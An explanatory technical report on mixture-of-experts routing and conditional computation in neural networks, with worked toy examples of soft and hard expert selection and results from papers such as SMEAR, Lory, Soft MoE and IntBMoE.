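# Conditional computation and mixture-of-experts routing: hard and soft selection of modules, and the case for modular networks

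## Modules, routers and conditional computation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training feeds the network examples, measures the error of each answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Usually, the network uses all its parameters for every answer. An image recogniser uses the same millions of weights for a photograph of a car as for one of a cat, including any weights that serve only to tell cat breeds apart. Engineers call such a network dense, or monolithic to emphasise that it has no internal divisions.

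Some networks contain modules, which are parts with their own parameters that run or stay idle as a unit, and a router, a small component that computes from each input which modules run and how much weight each one gets. Several of the largest language models of 2026 have this structure. Researchers developed it for two reasons, to reduce computation and to improve learning, and a design can achieve one without the other.

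### Storing more than one pays to run

*Exponentially Increasing the Capacity-to-Computation Ratio for Conditional Computation in Deep Learning* (Cho and Bengio, 2014) puts the ratio of parameters to computation in ordinary deep networks at about one. These networks use every parameter on each example, usually in a single multiplication and addition, so doubling the parameters doubles the computation. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no tests, has a far higher ratio because twenty tests are enough to pick one leaf out of about a million.

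A year earlier, Yoshua Bengio had proposed bringing this economy to neural networks in *Deep Learning of Representations* (Bengio, 2013). He called the idea conditional computation and built it on dropout, a training technique that switches off units of the network at random. Bengio suggested learning which units to switch off. Some units would act as gates, and the output of a gate would multiply the outputs of the units it controls. The program can skip the gated units only when the gate's output is exactly zero, because the product is then zero whatever they would have computed. Gated units can themselves gate others, which compounds the savings.

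Bengio wanted to borrow only part of the decision tree's design. A tree sends each example down one branch and generalises poorly to inputs far from those it has seen, so he proposed gates that open in many overlapping combinations. He also noted that rarely used parameters get few examples to learn from, and so need more data or stronger regularisation.

*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) aims to avoid visiting every parameter for every example by letting the input determine which ones to visit. Dropout does not use the input to choose which units to drop, so *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015) classes it as "unconditional" computation. A permanently pruned network is not conditional either, because although it needs less computation, it does the same amount along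 the same path for every input.

### Keeping different jobs apart

The other, older motive is to reduce interference between tasks. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, observed around 1990 that a single network trained on different subtasks at different times suffers strong interference, learns slowly and generalises badly. Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*, describe a trade-off between interference and transfer. If French sentences push a shared weight up by 0.1 and German sentences push it down by 0.1, the updates cancel and neither language gains anything. If both push the weight up, each benefits from the other's data, which is transfer. Complete separation prevents both interference and transfer. Modules allow partial separation, since two kinds of input can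 share some modules and not others.

Nowlan and Hinton trained networks to recognise ten vowels, spoken by 75 people, from two characteristic frequencies of each sound. On speakers held out of training, a single network misclassified 23.3% of the vowels, while a system of several small networks with a router misclassified 15.1%. Overfitting cannot explain the gap, because the single network's error on its own training data (21.8%, in a separate run on all the speakers) was higher than the modular system's error on new speakers. Interference can explain it, although the modular systems also started out with more parameters, in one case almost 3,600 against about 1,200.

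### Scores, weights and a toy layer

The router's work takes a few lines of arithmetic. Write x for the input and f₁, f₂, … fₙ for the modules. The router computes one number per module, the score sᵢ(x), which many papers call a logit. Usually a single matrix multiplication produces all the scores. A function called softmax then turns them into routing weights:

gᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(x))

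These weights are positive and sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of what the modules compute:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x)

Softmax is the common choice, but the formula does not depend on it. *Sigmoid Self-Attention has Lower Sample Complexity than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) compares it with a sigmoid version, which maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1. The weights then do not have to add up to a fixed total, so several modules can have a weight near one.

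The examples below use a toy layer with four modules, called experts. For one input, the router gives the experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and their outputs, if computed, would be 4, 1, 0 and −2. In a real network each output is a list of thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same for each entry.

| Expert | Score | exp(score) | Routing weight | Output | Weight × output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
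| 1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 | 4 | 2.576 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 | 1 | 0.237 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 | −2 | −0.064 |

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. A score one point higher gets about 2.7 times the weight, whether the scores run from −1 to 2 or from 99 to 102.

Soft selection adds up the last column, which gives about 2.75. This requires running all four experts, including the fourth, which contributes almost nothing.

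Hard selection runs only some of the experts. Top-2 routing runs experts 1 and 2, whose weights of 0.644 and 0.237 sum to 0.881. Dividing each weight by that total gives about 0.731 and 0.269, which sum to one. The output is 0.731 × 4 + 0.269 × 1, or about 3.19. Setting the other two scores to minus infinity before the softmax gives the same result, and Mu and Lin (2025) write the rule this way in *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts*. Top-1 routing at full weight runs only expert 1 and outputs 4.

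The same scores yield 2.75 when all four experts run, 3.19 when two run and 4 when only one runs. None of these is the correct answer that the others approximate, because training adapts the experts to whichever rule the designers chose. As the scores shift, the soft output changes smoothly, while the top-1 output stays at 4 until expert 2 overtakes expert 1, then drops to 1. That jump makes a router with hard selection awkward to train.

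Terminology varies. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) uses "dense" and "sparse" gating for what this report calls soft and hard selection. In *Modular Deep Learning*, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti (2023) classify language models that blend their top k experts as "top-k soft routing", because the selected experts still have graded weights. Below, "hard" means any rule under which some modules do not run.

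### The same arithmetic inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each have two main parts. The attention part passes information between tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately by expanding its list of numbers into a longer list, applying a simple nonlinear function and compressing the result. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward block with many such blocks, called experts, and a router. The router chooses experts for each token separately at each such layer, so two neighbouring words can pass through different experts.

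Mu and Lin give several reasons for putting the experts in a transformer's feed-forward blocks. These blocks account for a large share of the computation, and only some of their units respond to any given token even in a dense model. Attention is central to how a transformer works, and designers have been more reluctant to change it.

With this arrangement, a model's size needs two measures instead of one. Total parameters are what the model stores, and active parameters are what it uses on one token. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model built under a government programme. Its developers raised the number of experts per layer that the router can choose from to 256, from 192 in the previous version. The router still picks 8, and one further expert runs on every token. The total rose to 688 billion parameters, while the active count stayed at 33 billion.

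Two larger models came out the same year. The French company Mistral built Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026). The Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and 16 of 896 experts active, according to the lab's product site (Kimi, 2026). Mixtral 8x7B, from 2023, had a much larger share of its experts active, 2 of 8.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Source |
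| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% | Mu and Lin |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% | Franzen |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Kimi |

Kimi K3 runs under 2% of its experts on each token but 3.7% of its parameters, because attention and the other shared parts run on every token.

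Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each one addition or multiplication. Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion FLOPs per token, counting one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, while a dense model of the same total size would need 5.6 trillion. This rough estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens in attention. Conditional computation does not reduce memory requirements in the same way, because any expert may be needed for the next token and the machine has to keep them all accessible.

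### Four terms that run together

Papers on this subject use "conditional computation", "mixture of experts", "routing network" and "modular network" almost interchangeably. They name different sorts of thing.

Conditional computation saves compute by running only part of a network, chosen according to the input. It does not require experts. In Cho and Bengio's proposal, a layer derives a few bits from its input, for instance by checking whether each of several values exceeds a threshold, and uses the pattern of bits to look up which weights to apply. Ten bits can select among 1,024 sets of weights. Cho and Bengio ran no experiments on this design. Bengio gives a simpler example that was already in use, the first layer of a neural language model, which stores one list of numbers per word in the vocabulary and uses only the lists for the words in the sentence.

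A mixture of experts, as in the equation above, has parallel experts and a router that weights their outputs. Soft selection saves no computation. The toy layer computes all four experts to get 2.75, and the original 1991 design also computed all of its experts. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, introduced that design as a learning method, not a way to save computation.

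In the routing networks of Rosenbaum and colleagues, a router picks a module, applies it to the current state of the computation, then picks another to apply to the result. If one module adds 1 and another doubles, then starting from 3, adding and then doubling gives 8, while doubling and then adding gives 7. The order affects the result, and a weighted sum within a single layer cannot express this. Four modules and three steps allow 64 different routes.

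Calling a network modular implies that its parts do different jobs. Ruder and colleagues define modularity as a correspondence between the strongly connected parts of a system and the functions they perform, so that each module consistently performs its own function. This division of labour is the basis for hoping that modular networks will generalise better. One hope is that they will handle new combinations of familiar parts, which is called compositional generalisation. Ruder and colleagues give the example of Guaraní, which has no annotated data for training a grammatical parser. Engineers can train one module on the language and another on parsing, then combine the two to parse Guaraní. Another hope is that modular networks will adapt to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on, as when a speech recogniser trained on adults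 is given children's speech. If only one factor has changed, and one module handles that factor, retraining that module should be enough.

The router's arithmetic does not guarantee any such division. If the four experts in the toy layer all computed the same function, top-1 routing would still cut the computation needed to run them by three quarters, but no expert would specialize.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that some ordinary networks specialise without a router. Rosenbaum and colleagues had written in 2019 that such networks could in theory specialise groups of neurons for subtasks but in practice appear not to. The 2026 experiment trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on several cognitive tasks, then removed parts to see which tasks suffered. An index of double dissociation measured how far removing one part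 harmed task A and spared task B while removing another did the opposite. In networks with a common activation function, softplus, removing individual neurons gave an index of 0.59. In networks with another, tanh, removing individual neurons gave 0.00, but removing patterns of activity spread across many neurons gave 0.37 or 0.47, depending on the method. This specialisation saves no computation. In the tanh networks it is hard to see how it could, because the separate functions do not sit in separate neurons that a program could skip.

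### Fixed and learned routes

Selection can be hard or soft whether routing is fixed or learned, and Ruder and colleagues treat the two questions as independent. Under fixed routing, people decide in advance which module serves which input, so someone must already know the right division. In the Guaraní parser, for example, the engineer knows the language and the task and plugs in the modules for both. This selection is hard, and there is nothing for a router to learn. The language models in the table above also use hard selection, but their routers learn the choice during training. The 1991 mixture learned soft selection. Soft selection can also be fixed, though this is the least interesting combination. For example, if the toy layer's four experts each have a weight of one quarter, whatever the input, the output is 0.75.

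## Soft selection: blending all the modules

A soft router gives every module some weight, and the designer decides where in the computation the weights apply. The toy layer applies them to the modules' outputs. A layer can also apply them to the modules' parameters before any module runs, or to the tokens that go into the modules. This choice changes what the layer computes and has a large effect on how much computation it needs.

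Wherever the blend happens, the output changes smoothly with the router's scores. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each parameter affected the error, can therefore pass through the router as it does through the rest of the network, which is the main attraction of soft selection.

### Blending outputs

The formula y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x) does not settle how the modules learn. In the 1991 design, Jacobs and colleagues showed that the way of measuring the error affects whether the experts divide the work between them. Write t for the target, meaning the correct answer. They considered three measures:

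E₁ = (t − Σᵢ gᵢ fᵢ)²

E₂ = Σᵢ gᵢ (t − fᵢ)²

E₃ = −log Σᵢ gᵢ exp(−½ (t − fᵢ)²)

E₁, which earlier systems had used, is the error of the blended output. E₂ is the expected error when the router draws a single expert at random, with the routing weights as probabilities. E₃ is the negative logarithm of the target's likelihood, leaving out a constant, under a mixture of bell curves. Each curve is centred on one expert's output, and its probability is that expert's routing weight.

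Suppose the target is 10 and two experts with equal weights output 8 and 13, so that the blend y is 10.5. Training pushes each output in the direction that reduces the error:

| Measure | Its value | Push on expert i | Expert 1 (output 8) | Expert 2 (output 13) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E₁, error of the blend | 0.25 | 2gᵢ(t − y) | down 0.5 | down 0.5 |
| E₂, weighted sum of errors | 6.5 | 2gᵢ(t − fᵢ) | up 2 | down 3 |
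| E₃, mixture likelihood | 2.61 | hᵢ(t − fᵢ) | up 1.85 | down 0.23 |

Under E₁ the blend is slightly too high, so training lowers both experts' outputs, even though expert 1's is already too low. Each expert learns to cancel the error the others leave, and when one expert changes, the errors of all the others change too. Jacobs and colleagues describe this as cooperation, and it tends to produce solutions that use many experts for each case.

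Under E₂ each expert has to produce the whole answer, so the other experts' outputs cannot reverse the direction of its correction. The router also raises the weight of any expert whose error is below the weighted average. Here that is expert 1, with a squared error of 4 against an average of 6.5. An expert with a higher weight on a kind of input receives larger corrections there, so a small early advantage grows, and this competition leads to a division of labour.

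Early in training, when the weights are still about equal, E₂ corrects the worst expert fastest. E₃ fixes this by replacing the routing weight with a share, hᵢ = gᵢ exp(−½(t − fᵢ)²) / Σⱼ gⱼ exp(−½(t − fⱼ)²), which also depends on each expert's error. In the example the shares are 0.92 and 0.08, and the better expert moves about eight times as fast as the worse one.

Jacobs and colleagues tested E₃ on four vowels spoken by 75 people, training on 50 speakers and testing on the other 25. They compared mixtures of four or eight experts, each able to draw only a straight boundary between vowels, with single networks of 6 or 12 hidden units, which had roughly as many parameters. Every system classified 90% of the test cases correctly, but the mixtures reached the chosen training error in about half as many passes through the data, averaging 1,124 and 1,083 against 2,209 and 2,435. Nowlan and Hinton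 later ran a harder test with ten vowels, in which the mixtures were more accurate than the single networks. They also found that the way the experts divided the task depended strongly on which inputs the router received.

The speed result may be fragile. A rerun in cybertronai's code project, *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, did not reproduce the twofold speed-up. It did reproduce a clean split between front and back vowels, and its mixture had higher average test accuracy than a single network of matching size. The project is a demonstration, not a full study, so it casts doubt on the speed-up without settling the question.

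In every simulation, all but two or three experts ended with weights of effectively zero on every case, so the trained mixtures were barely soft. A mixture of eight experts therefore computed at least five outputs that contributed almost nothing to the result.

*Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993) arranges the routers in a tree. The top router weights the branches, a router at each branch weights the experts below it, and an expert's total weight is the product along its path. An expert with a weight of 0.6 inside a branch weighted 0.7 counts for 0.42 of the output. An ordinary decision tree fits each leaf only to the examples in its region, which makes the fit unstable. With soft boundaries, examples from neighbouring regions also influence an expert. The router learns how sharp each boundary should be. If its parameters for two branches are the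 vectors v₁ and v₂, the first branch gets weight 1/(1 + exp(−(v₁ − v₂)·x)) on input x. This function is close to a step when the two vectors differ greatly, and it is one half everywhere when they are the same.

They trained the tree by expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for problems where some information is missing, in this case which expert should handle each example. If that were known, fitting each expert would be a separate, easy regression problem. The expectation step estimates this missing information using the shares hᵢ, extended to the tree. The maximisation step then fits every expert to the whole data set, weighting each example by that expert's share, and fits the routers to reproduce the shares from the input alone. Repeating the two steps never lowers the likelihood, but the process can stop at a solution that is only locally the best.

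The test task was to predict the accelerations of a simulated robot arm with four joints. A tree of 16 experts reached a relative error of 0.10 after 35 passes through 15,000 examples, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. A single network with about as many parameters did slightly better, at 0.09, but needed 5,500 passes, and five of its ten runs never reached a reasonable error. Each pass takes more work in the tree, which solves a set of regression problems every time, but the network needed over 150 times as many passes, so the tree probably still took less computation overall. The tree's selection also became harder during training, with the shares starting near one half and moving towards zero or one for most examples.

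In both designs, the experts' outputs were predictions of the answer. *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever, 2013) instead stacks two mixture layers, each with its own router, and the second layer takes the blended output of the first as its input. With four experts per layer, the network has 16 combinations of experts but stores only eight.

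E₂ and E₃ cannot be used to train the inner layers of a stacked network, because they compare each expert's output with the correct answer, and an inner layer's output has no correct answer. The experts there learn from the error of the final result, passed back through the blend. Jacobs and colleagues had moved away from this cooperative arrangement, but the experts inside today's language models also learn this way.

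A division of labour still appeared. Eigen and colleagues trained on images of handwritten digits shifted at random by up to four pixels in each direction. The first router's weights came to depend on where the digit was and hardly at all on which digit it was, while the second router's weights did the reverse.

Under plain training, the experts that did best on the first few examples received higher weights, so they trained more and received still higher weights, until they dominated the rest. To prevent this, Eigen and colleagues kept a running total of each expert's weight and set an expert's weight to zero on the current example whenever its total exceeded the average by a fixed margin. They removed this rule once the experts were used evenly, then continued training.

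This division did little for accuracy. Eigen and colleagues compared four sizes of the stacked mixture with versions that had a single fixed expert in the second layer, and the mixture had lower test error at only two of the four sizes. At the largest size, its error was 1.42%, compared with 1.33% for the fixed-expert version and 1.30% for an ordinary network with as many parameters. On a set of speech recordings, all the variants had about the same test error. The design also saved no computation, and the researchers said the necessary next step was to use only the top few experts.

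### Blending parameters

Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, found a way to keep the blend and run only one expert. Their method, SMEAR, averages the experts' parameters using the routing weights and passes the input through the single merged expert that results. With θᵢ for the parameters of expert i, the output is

y = f(x; Σᵢ gᵢ θᵢ)

This requires all the experts to have the same shape, so that each parameter in one has a counterpart in the others.

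Merging parameters generally gives a different answer from merging outputs. Suppose two modules each multiply their input by a weight and then apply ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. Let the weights be 2 and −2, and the routing weights one half each. For an input of 1, the modules output 2 and 0, which average to 1. More generally, blending their outputs gives the input's absolute value. The merged module has a weight of 0, the average of 2 and −2, so it outputs 0 for every input. Without ReLU the two methods would agree. A merged expert may therefore not be able to do what the original experts do, so training has to find experts that still work when averaged.

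Suppose each expert consists of two matrices, one that expands each token's list of d numbers to m numbers and one that compresses it back. On a text of L tokens, each matrix needs Ldm multiplications and about as many additions, so running one expert takes 4Ldm operations and running all N takes 4NLdm. SMEAR merges the N experts into one, then runs the merged expert. Each expert has 2dm parameters, so at one operation per parameter the merge takes 2Ndm operations, and the total is (4L + 2N)dm.

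In the paper's text experiments, L was 128 and N was 8, so SMEAR takes 528dm operations, compared with 512dm for a single expert and 4,096dm for blending outputs. Muqeeth and colleagues count multiplications and additions separately when running an expert, but count only one operation per parameter when merging. Counting them separately in both steps raises SMEAR's total to 544dm, which is still close to that of a single expert.

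Merging saves computation only if it is done once per text. If every token had its own routing weights, each would need its own merge, and the computation would rise to 2,560dm by the paper's count or 4,608dm by the consistent count, more than blending the outputs takes. So SMEAR averages the representations of all the tokens, computes one set of routing weights from the average and uses the same merged expert for the whole text.

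Muqeeth and colleagues tested the method by adding small experts to two pretrained networks. They trained the language model T5 further on eight datasets of language tasks from the GLUE collection, with eight experts at each of 60 places in the network. They trained the image classifier ResNet18 on DomainNet, a set of images in six styles such as photographs, paintings and quick sketches, with six experts at each of eight places. The table gives the average score over five runs.

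| Method | GLUE | DomainNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blending outputs | 81.7 | 62.9 |
| SMEAR | 81.6 | 62.0 |
| One expert with as many parameters as all the experts together | 80.2 | 60.8 |
| Learned hard routing, best of the methods tried | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| Oracle routing by dataset or style label | 78.5 | 61.4 |
| Fixed hashing (a random expert for each example) | 66.9 | 52.4 |

The hard routers learned through gradient estimators, which approximate the missing gradient of a discrete choice. SMEAR beat all of these routers and matched or nearly matched the full blend. It also beat routing by dataset label, which suggests that strictly separating the datasets prevented some useful sharing.

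Nearly all of SMEAR's lead on GLUE comes from one of the eleven scores in the average, on CoLA, a dataset for judging whether sentences are grammatical. SMEAR scored 33.8 there and the hard routers between 1.3 and 14.1. Over the other ten scores, the best hard router averages 86.6 and SMEAR 86.4. SMEAR also benefited from dropping each expert at random a tenth of the time during training, which raised its GLUE average from 80.2 to 83.1 in a single-run comparison. Its lead on DomainNet is more reliable, since it beat every hard router by at least two points and scores varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 between runs.

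Blending the experts' outputs was only 1.2 times slower than SMEAR on GLUE and 1.3 times slower on DomainNet, because the experts were small additions to a large network that ran in full with both methods.

In SMEAR, the router sets the proportions in which the experts' parameters are blended. No expert processes an input by itself, in training or afterwards, so an "expert" is more a part of the blend than a component with its own job. The blends in the GLUE model were still quite concentrated. One router gave most datasets separate experts, but three datasets that compare pairs of sentences shared one. Another put most of the weight on the same expert for most datasets. The DomainNet blends were more spread out, although the routers shown in the paper used mainly two experts for the quick sketches.

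SMEAR computes its routing weights from an average over the whole text. This doesn't work for a language model trained to predict each token from the ones before it, because the weights would leak information about the tokens it is supposed to predict. *Lory* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) avoids the leak by splitting the text into segments of 256 tokens and computing each segment's routing weights from the average representation of the previous one, so each merged expert depends only on earlier text. When generating a reply, the model merges the experts once, based on the user's prompt, and uses the same merged expert throughout. Routing again at every segment made no substantial difference.

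A segment is a poor guide to the next one if the two come from unrelated documents, which often happens in ordinary training data because documents are placed in random order. Zhong and colleagues therefore placed similar documents side by side. They also trained a dense model for the first 5% of the steps and initialized the experts with copies of its feed-forward blocks. Without that warm-up, the model used far fewer experts.

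They trained models from scratch on 150 billion tokens. The largest stored 29.5 billion parameters and had a merged size of 1.5 billion. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. With 32 experts, a model with a merged size of 0.3 billion had a perplexity of 15.5 on books, against 18.0 for a dense model of 0.3 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, the figures were 12.3 and 13.6. Each dense model is the size of the merged model, about a twentieth of the stored total, so the comparison tests whether the extra stored parameters help at similar computation. By calculation, merging adds at most 12.5% more computation in the expert layers, but training ran 28% slower in practice.

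The more informative comparison is with Expert Choice, a hard-selection method in which each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it. At the 0.3 billion size with eight experts, Lory was better on all five test sets when both methods routed whole segments. When Expert Choice routed token by token, as it normally does, the results were mixed. Lory had lower perplexity on books (16.0 against 17.0) and Python code (12.5 against 13.6), but Expert Choice did better on general web text (12.8 against 13.3), the kind of text both had trained on. So exact gradients helped when both methods routed segments, but routing by segment instead of by token offset some of that advantage.

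At 7 billion parameters, Zhong and colleagues were limited to four experts and could not group similar documents, and perplexity on books fell only from 9.1 to 8.7. Serving many users at once also takes more memory, because the computer has to hold a separate merged expert for each conversation. As one remedy, Zhong and colleagues suggest training with soft selection and then converting the model to hard selection.

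*CAMEx* (2025), which merges modules in language models, keeps SMEAR's router scores but adds a matrix describing the curvature of the error, so the merge is more than a plain weighted average. *Model Merging* (2026) classes SMEAR with methods that recombine separately trained components for each input, including small add-on modules for an existing language model.

### Blending inputs

*From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) introduced Soft MoE, which keeps the experts separate and blends the tokens. Each expert has one or more slots, and each slot holds a weighted average of all the input tokens. An expert processes only its own slots. The layer then rebuilds each token as a weighted average of all the processed slots.

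The router computes a score sₜⱼ for every pair of token t and slot j and uses the same scores twice:

Dispatch weights: Dₜⱼ = exp(sₜⱼ) / Σₜ′ exp(sₜ′ⱼ), which sum to one over the tokens

Combine weights: Cₜⱼ = exp(sₜⱼ) / Σⱼ′ exp(sₜⱼ′), which sum to one over the slots

In a small example, two tokens have values 10 and 20, and two experts have one slot each. Expert 1 doubles its input and expert 2 adds 1.

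| | Score for slot 1 | Score for slot 2 | Dispatch to slot 1 | Dispatch to slot 2 | Combine from slot 1 | Combine from slot 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token A (10) | 2 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Token B (20) | 1 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Slot 1 holds 0.731 × 10 + 0.269 × 20, or about 12.7, and slot 2 holds about 17.3. The experts turn these into 25.4 and 18.3. The output for token A is 0.881 × 25.4 + 0.119 × 18.3, or about 24.5, and the output for token B is the plain average, about 21.8. Each expert runs once, and each token's output combines the results of both experts.

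*Routers in Vision Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes hard and soft routers with the same pair of tables. In a hard router, every entry of the dispatch table is 0 or 1, because a token either goes to an expert or does not. In Soft MoE, the entries are fractions.

The amount of computation depends on the number of slots, not the number of experts. With 196 slots, an image cut into 196 patches, each a token, needs 196 expert runs, as many as the feed-forward block of a dense model would need. Those runs can be divided among 8 experts or 196. Computing the scores adds work, but no more than a simple attention step does. Training speed barely changed as Puigcerver and colleagues went from 8 experts to 4,096, whereas the hard routers slowed sharply beyond about a thousand. Every expert also gets the same number of slots, so the load is even.

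The models were trained on a private collection of four billion labelled images, then trained further on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories. The dense models are vision transformers (ViT) in several sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Billion FLOPs per image | Milliseconds per image | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT L/16 (dense) | 333 million | 123 | 4.9 | 88.5% |
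| ViT H/14 (dense) | 669 million | 334 | 8.6 | 88.9% |
| Soft MoE B/16, 128 experts | 3.7 billion | 32 | 1.5 | 88.5% |
| Soft MoE L/16, 128 experts | 13.1 billion | 111 | 4.8 | 89.2% |

The smaller Soft MoE matches the accuracy of the dense L/16 model with about a quarter of the computation, but it has eleven times as many parameters and so needs more memory. Soft MoE also did better than hard routing for any given amount of training computation, whether the routing picked experts for each token or tokens for each expert.

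An ablation of Soft MoE, which removed parts of the method one at a time, separates the value of having experts from the value of routing. With ten training examples per category on ImageNet, the dense model reached 62.3% accuracy. A version that sent the first token to the first expert, the second to the second and so on, regardless of the image, reached 69.1%. Full Soft MoE reached 74.8%. So more than half of the gain over the dense model came from giving different positions in the image their own parameters, without any learned routing.

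Puigcerver and colleagues found that one slot per expert worked best. Two slots belonging to the same expert tended to become alike, so doubling the experts helped more than doubling the slots. Every token contributes to every slot, and the router sets the proportions in which the tokens are mixed for each expert. Every expert is always used, but the method saves computation because each one processes only a few blended tokens.

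The same averaging keeps Soft MoE out of standard language models. Each slot mixes all the tokens in the input, including those that a left-to-right model has yet to write. Attention layers solve this problem with a mask that hides later tokens. Puigcerver and colleagues thought a mask might work for Soft MoE too, but warned that it could tie particular experts to particular positions in the text, and left the question open. Because Soft MoE mixes in later tokens, Muqeeth and colleagues had to omit it from their GLUE test. On DomainNet, Soft MoE scored 60.5, a little above the best hard router and 1.5 points below SMEAR.

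*Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (2024) used Soft MoE outside image classification, in agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Making the experts narrower had no significant effect on the performance of one such agent, Rainbow.

### Soft and hard selection side by side

Most of these papers compare their own method with a few others, but *IntBMoE* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests SMEAR, Lory and Soft MoE against several hard routers on the same tasks. It distinguishes how many experts contribute to a token's output, how many experts the computer runs, and how many merged sets of parameters it has to build. With hard selection, few experts contribute and few run. With output blending, every expert contributes and every expert runs. With SMEAR, every expert contributes and the computer runs only one merged expert, but it has to build a new set of parameters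 for each routing decision.

The vision models were small, with eight layers, and trained from scratch on ImageNet. The language models had 18 layers and trained on MiniPile, a 6-gigabyte collection of text. For language, Cheng and colleagues built a Soft MoE whose slots use only the current and earlier tokens, and a SMEAR that merges experts separately for each token. The hard routers below are the top-1 rule of the Switch Transformer, the router of the language model DeepSeek-V3, and Expert Choice.

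| Method | Selection | ImageNet accuracy | Billion FLOPs per image | MiniPile perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense model | none | 66.4% | 1.45 | 16.66 |
| Switch Transformer | hard | 70.0% | 1.46 | 15.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 design | hard | 70.8% | 2.38 | 15.06 |
| Expert Choice | hard | 71.7% | 1.96 | not tested |
| SMEAR | soft | 71.8% | 1.49 | 15.13 |
| Soft MoE | soft | 71.2% | 1.66 | 15.05 |
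| Lory | soft | 69.6% | 2.00 | 15.67 |
| IntBMoE | both | 73.8% | 3.46 | 14.59 |

Soft selection has no general advantage here. SMEAR is 0.1 points ahead of Expert Choice on images and uses less computation, but it is slightly behind both hard routers on text. The left-to-right Soft MoE works, which answers a question Puigcerver and colleagues left open, but it only matches the DeepSeek-V3 design. The exact gradients that motivated SMEAR and Lory do not seem to improve much on a well-made hard router at this scale. Lory's weak result may be partly due to the setting, since its own tests relied on grouped documents and much more text.

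Cheng and colleagues' own design, IntBMoE, combines the two kinds of selection. Each layer has eight blocks, each made by merging all 16 experts in a shared pool, and the router picks two blocks for each token. IntBMoE did best on both tasks, but it used more than twice SMEAR's computation per image, so the comparison was not at equal computation. AMap, Alibaba's map application, uses a version of it to predict which places a user is likely to visit. In a one-week trial, that version raised the click-through rate by a relative 2.4% over the previous model, which had no experts, and took 19 milliseconds on average to respond.

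IntBMoE can meet AMap's limit of 60 milliseconds because its merging recipes do not depend on the input. After training, the program merges the blocks once and stores them. The blend is then fixed, like the toy layer with a weight of one quarter on every expert, and the router makes only a hard selection of two blocks out of eight. LapSum SoftMoE, another 2026 method that Cheng and colleagues cite, has a similarly misleading name, since it is a smoothed form of top-k routing and not a descendant of Soft MoE.

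## Hard selection: running only a few modules

Hard selection saves computation by leaving most modules idle. Designs differ in three main ways. The router can pick the best modules for each input, or the best inputs for each module. It can decide separately for every token, or once for a whole text or task. The network can run a fixed number of modules, such as one, or a number that varies with the input.

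### Picking experts for each token

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, put a mixture-of-experts layer between the two recurrent layers of a language model. For each position, their router computes a score for every expert and adds random noise, so that an expert with a slightly lower score is sometimes chosen. It then runs the k experts with the highest resulting scores and weights them as in the toy layer's top-2 example. The largest version in one series of tests had 4,096 experts of about a million parameters each and ran four of them per position. Its perplexity was 24% lower than that of models using about the same computation and no extra experts.

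This kind of selection is hard in which experts run and soft in how much each one counts. *Variational Routing* (2026) writes the two parts separately:

y = Σᵢ zᵢ pᵢ fᵢ(x)

Here zᵢ is 1 for a selected expert and 0 for the others, and pᵢ is the routing weight. Ruder and colleagues therefore place top-k routing between hard and soft selection, which are the ends of a range. In the toy layer, running three of the experts gives 2.91, between the 3.19 of top-2 routing and the 2.75 of the full blend. Larger gaps between the scores move a router toward hard selection. If all the toy scores were ten times larger, expert 1 would have a weight of 0.99995, and even soft selection would output almost exactly 4.

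Shazeer and colleagues noted that top-k routing creates "theoretically scary discontinuities" but had not seen them cause trouble. One likely reason is that the lowest-scoring expert selected also has the smallest weight. Suppose expert 1 in the toy layer has a score of 2 and experts 2 and 3 are tied at 0.5. Under top-2 routing, swapping expert 2 for expert 3 moves the output only from 3.45 to 3.27, compared with the drop from 4 to 1 under top-1 routing.

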